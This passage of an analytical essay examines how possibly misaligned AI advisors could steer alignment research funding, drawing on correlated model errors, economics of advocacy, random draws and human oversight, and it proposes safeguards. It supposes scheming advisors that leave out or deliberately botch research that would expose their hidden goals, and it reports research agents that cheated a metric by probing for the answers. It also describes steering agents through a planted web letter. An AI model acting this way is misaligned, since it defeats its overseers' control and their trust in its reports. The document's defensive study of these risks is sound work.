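In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an expert in AI, to review research in the field. He presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

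Lighthill found value in practical automation and in using computers to study the brain, but dismissed the work that connected them, especially attempts to build intelligent robots. He was right that programs that handled small problems often failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. His judgement that AI might not be a valid field was much harder to support.

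According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards. The council had published replies alongside the report, including a long defence by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, so a lack of opposing views doesn't explain the loss of funding.

Support returned after about ten years. In 1982 a review by Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. In 1984 the government started a large computing programme that included AI.

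Historians again disagree about the cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Bushell adds that the council was worried about the cost of American computers and that internal conflicts had already divided the Edinburgh department. The council might well have cut the money anyway and used the report to justify the cut. In 1982 Lighthill even claimed that the reorganisation after the report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish.

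Neither case involved a hidden aim, and in both the advice matched what important funders already wanted. The cases still show that people can combine accurate criticism of part of a field with a doubtful judgement about all of it, and that a field may take ten years or more to recover. But they are a poor guide to the average delay. Both are famous because the neglected research later succeeded. If nobody had returned to that research, there would be no delay to measure, and critics who rightly stop a bad line of research rarely become famous for it.

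### Whether faster research shortens the delay

AI could make these delays much shorter. Rosenblatt needed expensive machines and years of work, whereas a funder today could have AI agents try a neglected method within days. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, AI was far cheaper than human experts. Chen and colleagues report that an AI acting as a researcher trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly the same score on an alignment test as the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. If neglected research becomes this cheap, funders can afford to revisit much of it, and bad advice will do less lasting harm.

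This works best for research with a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues note that without benchmarks their agents have nothing to improve against. An agenda could remain slow and expensive if researchers still need to work out what to measure, and the funder would also have to think of revisiting it.

The delay also has to be shorter than the time until a company deploys a dangerous model. Suppose a neglected agenda needs five years of work and such a model is two years away. If AI makes all research ten times faster, the agenda needs six months but the model arrives in less than two and a half months, so the results are still too late. If AI speeds up the agenda tenfold and the development of more capable models only threefold, the model is eight months away and the results arrive in time.

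Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A company could delay deployment until the neglected alignment work is done, but it would first have to know that the work was missing.

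## Whether several advisors or a random draw would limit the influence

A foundation that doubts one AI advisor could ask three, each from a different company. Suppose each advisor picks the better of two agendas 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so a majority is right about 65% of the time. This rises to 73% with nine advisors and 98% with 101.

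A panel also dilutes one member's bias. Suppose two agendas are equally good, and one advisor always recommends interpretability while the others are equally likely to recommend either. A foundation that asks only the biased advisor funds interpretability every time. On a panel of three, interpretability wins unless both of the others vote against it, so it wins 75% of the time. On a panel of nine, it wins 64% of the time. But if two members of a panel of three share the bias, interpretability wins every time.

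Voting can even make the advice less accurate. If three advisors are each right only 40% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 35% of the time. Advisors might be this unreliable on questions about research that could expose an AI's goals if several of them were misaligned.

### How many independent advisors a panel is worth

Let ρ be the average correlation between two advisors' errors. It is 0 if one advisor's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each advisor's error has variance σ², the average of n errors has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent errors has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisors:

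m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten advisors at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more advisors with the same correlation can't raise it above 2.

| Correlation between errors | 3 advisors | 10 advisors | 100 advisors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
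| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, not how often a majority vote will be right. It also doesn't account for a constant bias. If every advisor rates every interpretability proposal one point too high, their errors on those proposals may be uncorrelated, but the average of a hundred advisors' ratings will still be one point too high.

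### How often current models err together

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

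*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

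| Panel | Task | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same 6 plus 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 9 models (Kohli) | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Similarly, the 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled shopping data, were worth about 2.6 judges.

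Choosing advisors from different companies does not reliably make their errors independent. In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between several of Google's. In *SynthAVE* the gap was larger, at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. A funder therefore has to measure the advisors' independence and can't infer it from who developed them.

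More capable models may also be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

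The average correlation between models can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the rate that the correlations between pairs would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but a funder who consults many advisors is relying on at least one of them to get such questions right.

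All these tests use questions with known answers, and none covers advice on alignment agendas. The preferences that Trehan and Chopra found several models to share are closer to such advice, but they can't be used to calculate an error correlation because nobody knows which choices were right.

Forecasting is another partial comparison. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models are also several generations old.

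The evidence on open-ended questions, which are more like "What should we fund?", is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often produced strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8, although pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often. The original study also had no comparison with people, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. But the similarity is real for some requests. Of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

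### When rival interests help

A court hears both sides because each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. A foundation could likewise choose advisors with different goals, and economists have worked out when this succeeds.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider advisors who know all the relevant facts and can omit some, but can't lie because the facts are verifiable. Even a naive decision maker then reaches the fully informed decision, as long as at least one advisor prefers it whenever the decision maker is about to choose something else. That advisor will reveal the missing facts. For example, advocates of oversight research and of interpretability would each report the damaging facts about the other's field, such as failed interpretability experiments.

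Two advisors who each argue for a different project have no reason to mention a third that is better than both. If the third project could expose both advisors' hidden goals, they share a reason to leave it out, even if they disagree strongly about the other two.

Funders often cannot verify what an advisor tells them, as when it gives its opinion of an untried method. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study two fully informed experts who speak in turn about a decision on a single scale, such as how much to spend on interpretability. If both experts want to spend more than the funder would, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If one wants to spend more and the other less, consulting both always helps, and a round of rebuttals can lead them to reveal everything they know.

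*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a funder can do better when the decision has several parts. Suppose the foundation has separate budgets for interpretability and oversight. One advisor wants too much spent on interpretability but agrees with the foundation about oversight, while the other wants too much spent on oversight but agrees about interpretability. The foundation can ask each advisor about the budget they agree on. This works however strong the biases are, but the foundation has to know them, and they have to point in different directions. If both advisors want too little spent on interpretability, the foundation can't safely rely on either for advice about it.

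Competition can also improve the advisor's pilot study described earlier, in which a success left the funder's estimate at exactly 50%, just enough for a grant. A rival who wants no agenda funded could respond to each success by proposing a further test that lowers the estimate to 49% in 98% of cases and raises it to 100% in the rest. The funder would then refuse nearly everything, so the first advisor does better by proposing a more revealing pilot. One or the other can gain from a further test until the funder knows which agendas are sound. The funder then backs the 30 sound agendas in every 100 and no others.

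*Competition in Persuasion* (Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, 2017) shows that more competition among persuaders can leave the decision maker with less information unless each persuader can add any feasible information to what the others provide. In alignment research, no test reveals with certainty whether an agenda is sound, and a rival advisor may not have the computing power to run the best test available.

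| Work | What the advisors must want | Must the funder know their biases? | Can the funder verify what they report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Someone prefers the informed decision to each alternative | No | Yes |
| Krishna and Morgan | Opposite changes on one scale | Yes | No |
| Battaglini | Changes in different directions on several questions | Yes | No |
| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Opposed outcomes, for full disclosure | No | Yes |

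All four models assume that the advisors act separately, but copies of one misaligned AI could act together even without communicating. Funders also don't know a misaligned AI's biases, because even its developer has missed them. Advisors from competing companies might have opposed commercial interests but a common interest in avoiding exposure. One company's AI might benefit if a competitor's AI were shown to have hidden goals, but a method that read goals in the competitor's network would probably work on its own network too.

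### Debate and mixed panels

Debate between AIs is meant to create the opposed interests that these theories need. A developer can reward each debater for winning, so that one gains whenever the other loses. Debate suits claims that a judge can check, such as whether an experiment had a proper control group. It could also help with some factual disagreements among researchers, but even the best possible debate about how to weigh importance against tractability may leave the judge with a choice of values.

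Two AIs trained to win debates may still want other things. Two copies with a hidden goal might argue hard about everything except the research that threatens that goal. The foundation could reduce this risk by having a person choose the proposals to debate, including some that neither AI suggested. A debater would then have to attack the threatening proposal openly or lose on purpose, instead of leaving it out.

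Letting panel members confer can also reduce their independence. Quadir (City St George's, University of London, August 2026) describes research in which groups built from the same AI model and given the same task settled on opposite outcomes only because one group was larger. A funder may therefore get a different recommendation from five conferring copies than from fifty. Conferring also has benefits. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 936 research agents exchanged 9,500 messages over 12 weeks and routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public. A funder can keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting written recommendations before the advisors talk.

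Adding human advisors may bring more independence than adding more AIs. Suppose three AI advisors have errors correlated at 0.56, as in Hossain and colleagues' test, three human advisors have errors correlated at 0.2, and each pair of an AI and a person has a correlation of 0.1. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.21, so the six advisors are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones. Six AIs correlated at 0.56 would be equivalent to only 1.6. The mixed panel would also fall to 1.6 if the people read the AIs' advice first and all the correlations rose to 0.56.

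The assumed correlation of 0.1 between AIs and people could be too low. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors across topics. That comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that models learned some of their errors from people. Spiro also looked for AI influence on human forecasts for 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Skilled forecasters may also defer to AI less than a busy funder would.

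Making a panel more diverse can also make it less accurate if the extra advisors are weaker. On the 400 cases above, adding small open models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On 300 harder cases about safety, where the three were individually right only 71% of the time, the mixed panel was slightly more accurate than the three together, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Comparing alignment proposals is probably more like the harder cases, because current models are barely better than guessing at it.

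For advice on research agendas, a panel may be more useful for finding options than for voting on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A funder who only counts votes would lose many of the right answers that a minority gives. One who reads every suggestion could pick out a good project that a single advisor proposed, if they recognise it as good.

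### Letting chance choose

If several advisors share a preference, a random draw can keep them from fully determining which agenda gets funded. Suppose an honest ranking would put an advisor's favourite agenda a close second. If the foundation funds only the top agenda, a slight change to the scores can raise the favourite's chance of funding from 0 to 100%. If the foundation instead draws one of five agendas at random, weighted by the advisor's scores, increasing the favourite's weight from 20% to 25% raises its chance by five percentage points.

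Averroes Labs studied random draws for a different purpose, to stop AI agents from duplicating one another's work. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) reports that 120 agents, each choosing its own AI safety project, overlapped about as much as if they had picked at random from 60 equally likely projects. With a weighted random draw, they overlapped as if they had picked from about 890. Of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents, about 119 would share a project if there were 60 equally likely projects, and about 8 would if there were 890.

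The method works as follows:

1. The agent divides the field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight according to how much promising work the option contains, ignoring how crowded it seems.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator.
4. It repeats these steps within that option until it reaches a single question that a first experiment could test.

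The random draw seems to account for the difference, because agents that listed options and then picked their favourite didn't make clearly more varied choices than agents with no help.

A draw can also test an advisor, because it funds some projects that the advisor opposed. Exposing the false 40% forecasts in the earlier example would take about 47 such projects. If the foundation makes 50 grants a year and draws five of them from projects the advisor opposed, starting that many would take more than nine years. Ten foundations that pooled their results could start them within a year, though they would still have to wait for the projects to finish.

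### Who writes the options

A random draw cannot select an agenda that the advisor leaves off the list. An advisor can also raise the chances of its favourite by dividing it into several entries. If the foundation gives every entry an equal chance, and the advisor lists four kinds of interpretability and one kind of oversight, interpretability is drawn 80% of the time. Weighting the entries can prevent this, but somebody has to choose the weights.

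If the draw is held in stages, small biases multiply. An advisor that halves a project's chance at each of three stages cuts its overall chance to an eighth of what it would have been. At each stage, the bias could look like an ordinary difference of judgement.

People could write the list themselves, or combine lists from several advisors. If three advisors each independently omit a certain agenda 30% of the time, all three omit it 2.7% of the time. If they always omit the same agendas, all three omit it 30% of the time. The foundation could also give every agenda that a qualified person proposes a minimum chance of being drawn, whatever weight the advisor assigns it.

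Agents that choose their own projects may get their method, or their options, from a web page. In a follow-up, Averroes Labs ran about 5,300 research agents, built on six Claude and GPT models, and added to their search results a link to a letter recommending the random draw. Fantl and colleagues tried about 50 versions of the letter. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The earlier title told agents to draw a project at random, and the new one offered advice on choosing a good project when many other agents are also choosing.

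The letter's purpose was open and probably benign, but someone else could use the same technique to recommend a particular agenda without writing anything false. Good advice worked better than commands. Orders in the title or opening line made agents skip the letter, and asking them to pass it on to colleagues cut the number of Claude Opus agents that followed it from 56 of 105 to 29 of 105.

This influence has limits. The researchers put the link in the search results themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get a page to appear there. OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened the letter in 221 attempts, whatever its title. Claude Opus usually opened it, but only 18 of 70 agents followed the method.

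Shared reading also makes advisors less independent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how misaligned ideas could spread directly from agent to agent or through an environment that many agents share, such as a popular website. It cites research that found the risk of direct spread is currently easy to reduce. A funder could give each advisor different documents or let some work without web access.

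### What variety costs

A draw sometimes funds a project that everyone expects to be worse. Suppose four projects have a 50%, 45%, 40% and 35% chance of success. A good advisor picks the first, while a draw with equal odds succeeds 42.5% of the time. Averroes Labs couldn't measure this loss for its own method.

When many agents can't coordinate, a random draw reduces duplicate work. If ten agents all choose the project with a 50% chance of success, and duplicate work adds nothing, the expected number of successes is 0.5. If each agent instead picks at random from ten projects that each have a 40% chance, they cover about 6.5 different projects on average, and the expected number of successes is 2.6. A single foundation making ten grants can avoid duplicates without a draw, but it could still use one to limit a biased advisor's influence and to learn about the projects that advisor opposes.

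Varied ideas may improve results even for a single agent. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning competitions. Agents that planned a wider range of model types in their first few ideas tended to win more medals. In a controlled experiment on 22 competitions, telling agents to generate similar ideas lowered the share of attempts that won a medal by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

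About half of that fall came from two competitions in which the less varied agents kept trying and failing to get the same model to work. Variety therefore helped partly by protecting against technical failure, and that protection may matter less as agents become better programmers. The experiment also compared the usual variety with deliberately reduced variety, so it doesn't show that agents would benefit from more than usual. And because competitions are scored, an agent can try five ideas and keep the best, whereas a foundation that funds five alignment agendas may not be able to tell which one worked.

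How much variety to seek depends partly on how likely the advisor is to be biased. Suppose that, among the four projects above, an honest advisor picks the best and a biased one picks the worst. Following the advice then beats an even draw if the chance of bias is below 50%. At 10%, the recommended project succeeds 48.5% of the time, six percentage points more than one drawn at random. But this comparison treats all successes as equally valuable, and a method for finding hidden goals is most valuable when the advisor has a hidden goal. That is a reason to give such methods a better chance in the draw than their expected success rates alone would suggest.

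## Whether human-set agendas would limit the influence

A foundation that distrusts every AI advisor could adopt a human-set agenda, in which people fix the goals or the division of resources and AI only carries out research within those limits. At least one leading company, OpenAI, says that people still set its research priorities. But this arrangement limits an AI's influence only if people do more than approve what the AI suggests.

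### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project best for her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. He recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it because choosing blindly could be worse.

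The model can be applied to the foundation and its advisor. Let E be the probability that the foundation finds out for itself what the projects are worth, and e the probability that the advisor does. Let B be the value of the best project to the foundation, and α the fraction of that value it gets, on average, from the advisor's favourite. Before the cost of its own investigation, the foundation can expect:

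E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the foundation knows enough to choose a project 20% of the time, the advisor knows enough 90% of the time, and the advisor's favourite is worth half as much as the best project. The foundation then makes its own choice in 20% of cases, approves the advisor's in 72%, and funds nothing in the other 8%. It gets 56% of the possible value, compared with 20% if it ignored the advisor. It is therefore sensible for the foundation to approve the advisor's choices even if it knows the advisor wants something else.

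People also have less reason to study a field themselves as their advisor improves. If the foundation finds the best project itself, it gets that project's full value, B, instead of e × α × B. With the figures above, it gains 55% of B. If it believed that α was 0.9, it would expect to gain only 19%, so it would probably do less research of its own and be less likely to discover that it had trusted the advisor too much.

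Aghion and Tirole find that real authority also moves to the subordinate when the boss has too much to supervise or must decide quickly. If their aims differ enough, the subordinate does better by withholding information that would help the boss investigate. An AI advisor might similarly fail to mention a good survey of the field that would let the foundation's staff compare the agendas themselves.

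The model fits a scheming AI imperfectly because it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always has some value to the boss, and a scheming AI's favourite might be worthless or harmful. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed boss can sometimes deal with harmful projects by approving nothing until the subordinate has ruled them out. This requires evidence that the boss can verify, which an advisor can seldom give about research that nobody has done.

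People may find an AI easier to control than an employee in one respect. Subordinates in the model put in less effort if they expect the boss to overrule them, so tighter control reduces their initiative. There is no obvious reason why an AI would behave like this.

### Do people correct a biased AI?

The best evidence on whether people follow biased recommendations comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave participants a job description and five CVs, and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so a participant who chose three suitable candidates had to favour one group.

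The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. For well-paid jobs, a moderately biased AI recommended white candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, participants favoured white candidates 9% of the time.

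Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, concludes in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. But participants showed little resistance even to an AI that recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. In some conditions, the recommendations also influenced participants who called them poor, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

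Alignment funders may often face a similar choice between options that seem about equally good, since the researchers who judged proposals for TASTE agreed little more often than chance before they talked. Following the AI then has no visible downside. But the participants in the hiring study were paid volunteers with four minutes and no stake in the outcome, while a foundation's staff may spend weeks on a decision and know the applicants. The AI also never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the study can't show whether people would follow it to a clearly worse choice.

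Expertise may not protect people much from AI influence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared an AI that recommended answers with one that helped people examine hypotheses. The recommendations led people to require less evidence before reaching a judgement, and experts were as susceptible as novices. People performed equally well with both designs but made a different mix of errors. A funder that tracked only how often its decisions turned out well would miss such a change.

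There is also evidence that people can find AI advice convincing without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between conditions. This result may not apply to research funding, because people may already have firm views about giving money away, while a funder may have none about an untried method.

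The experiments make the fifth premise plausible, especially when a decision is hurried or the options look alike. But none of the participants was choosing a research agenda, so the experiments don't show how often research funders would follow a biased AI.

### What each level of control leaves open

People can fix an agenda at several levels. The table uses the foundation's programme on deceptive AI as an example.

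| What people fix | Example | What the AI can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a reliable way to tell when a model is lying | How to measure progress and which projects to try |
| Metric | The score on a set of honesty tests | How to raise the score, including ways that don't make models more honest |
| Share of resources | $3 million for interpretability | Which interpretability projects get the money |
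| Project | Look for traces of deception inside one model | The method, the data and the reading of the results |
| Method | Train a small detector on the model's internal activity | The details, and how much effort goes into making it work |
| Stopping rule | Continue for two years unless three agreed tests fail | Whether the project is ready for a fair test by then |

Humans can control one level of a research agenda without controlling the others. For example, a foundation could reserve $3 million for interpretability but let an AI choose the projects, and the AI could pick only those with no chance of exposing a hidden goal.

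#### Goals

The wording of a goal can have a large effect on which questions an AI pursues. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had coding agents choose their own research questions from instructions that described the research area in only a sentence or two. When Fujimura reworded that description between 13 trial runs, the topics of the agents' questions changed a great deal. These were not controlled experiments, so the wording may not explain all of the change.

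A much larger trial suggests that people have to specify more than a theme if they want new questions. In that 12-week project, which ended in November 2026, 35 laboratories chose the themes, models and budgets, and 936 agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but without human direction they clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

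The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with similar human ones. The agent papers scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05, against 7.45). Two AI models judged the papers, and AI reviewers may overrate AI writing. If they did, the scores overstate the agents' lead in rigour and understate the humans' lead in novelty.

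*Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, points out that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. Some agents may have had more human help than the reports show.

#### Metrics

When people fix a metric as well as a goal, agents can do very well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

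The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted the set to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. An AI can therefore satisfy a human-chosen metric without serving its purpose, although these agents were not steering research by giving advice.

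Even a legitimate high score may not predict results outside the experiment. Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they hadn't drawn a strong enough signal from the model, not because the method can't work. They don't report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

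In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the ten-problem study described earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made their metric harder to exploit. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks for each problem, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also tested the methods on another benchmark that they had hidden from the agents, and for all ten problems the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it.

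People can therefore keep a good deal of control by designing a metric carefully. But a foundation that funded only what it could measure this well would leave out much of alignment research.

#### Resources, projects and methods

The findings of the two Anthropic studies seem to conflict on whether people should tell agents where to start. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team of nine a different research direction, and gave another team no directions. The first team progressed faster and reached a higher final score. Agents in the other team soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs.

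Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, and giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents had read the same literature, most of it written by people. That shared reading might also explain why assigned directions mattered less than in the earlier study, though nobody has tested this.

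A result of no difference is fairly good news for a foundation worried about steering, because people could then choose the agents' starting point without losing performance. However, the agents only had to give the human idea a fair trial and could then abandon it. The study doesn't show how well they would perform if they had to keep to it, or whether an agent with a hidden goal would give an unwelcome idea a fair trial.

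In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it. Assigning broad directions and leaving the steps to the agents worked better, but it also gives an agent more opportunity to make a method it disfavours fail.

Setting aside resources for an agent doesn't ensure that it will use them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and computing time for experiments. The researchers encouraged the agents to use their budgets, but both left more than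 half of the $3,000 unspent.

#### Stopping

Kirgis and colleagues also showed that AI agents can drop an ambitious project after people have approved it. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors. They tested them on small datasets, often ones they had made up or selected by hand, and gave up because the results were poor. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

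The researchers had expected this problem and told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours. But they let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents still committed themselves too early. A rule like this gives humans only weak control if an AI decides when it applies.

The people who wrote the two original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, but they knew that AI had written them, and two papers are a small sample. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. The agents in the main trials used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models, which may have better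 judgement.

The researchers found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented their results. Poor judgement seems to explain what happened, but a scheming agent could end a project that threatened it in the same way, by testing it badly and honestly reporting that it failed. A foundation could guard against this by requiring a minimum sample size before anyone abandons a project and having a person check that the minimum was met.

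The foundation could also let agents start projects freely and step in later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. In their model, the boss reverses a decision only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of reversing it, so smaller losses go uncorrected. The foundation would also never review a project that the agents hadn't proposed.

### Safeguards

#### Ranking the options first

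The foundation's staff could rank the proposals before they see the AI's recommendations, and give a written reason for every later change. In the hiring experiment, the recommendations appeared beside the CVs, so participants had no earlier judgement of their own to compare them with. Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether ranking first would have reduced the effect, but it would at least give the foundation a record of how much the advice had changed its decisions.

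The foundation's staff should not show the AI their ranking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. An AI that knew the staff's ranking might favor arguments for it in the same way, giving them a false sense of confirmation. Ranking first also doesn't add projects that are missing from the list, so people need to write at least part of the list too.

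#### Reserving money for disfavoured agendas

A reserve keeps some research going that the advisor would have stopped, and it doesn't require the random draws discussed above. If the foundation reserves 20% of its budget for agendas that the advisor ranks low, and these are half as productive as the rest, its expected results fall by 10%.

A scheming advisor could get around a simple version of this rule. If the foundation funds the top five of ten projects and reserves a grant for the lowest-ranked one, the advisor can rank a project that threatens it eighth, where it gets nothing. It would be safer for people to decide which agendas qualify for reserved money and which projects receive it. For example, they could reserve money for research that could expose or change an AI's goals, whatever rank the advisor gives it.

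#### Asking only checkable questions

A foundation could ask an AI whether anyone has tested a method on larger models instead of asking whether the method deserves funding. Staff can check the answer to the first question, and answering it gives the AI less opportunity to decide how much each consideration should count.

The AI could still choose which true facts to mention. To limit this, the foundation could ask it the same questions about every proposal, such as how many published tests the method has failed and whether independent teams have repeated its successes. The foundation would lose some useful advice, since an AI might notice a problem nobody thought to ask about. As a compromise, the staff could ask for open-ended comments only after making a provisional decision.

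#### Separating the advisor from the work

An AI that both advises on a method and runs the trial could run it badly and then cite the failure as evidence for its advice. Having a different system run the trial prevents this, but it doesn't help if the advisor can design the trial to mislead, so someone else should design it as well.

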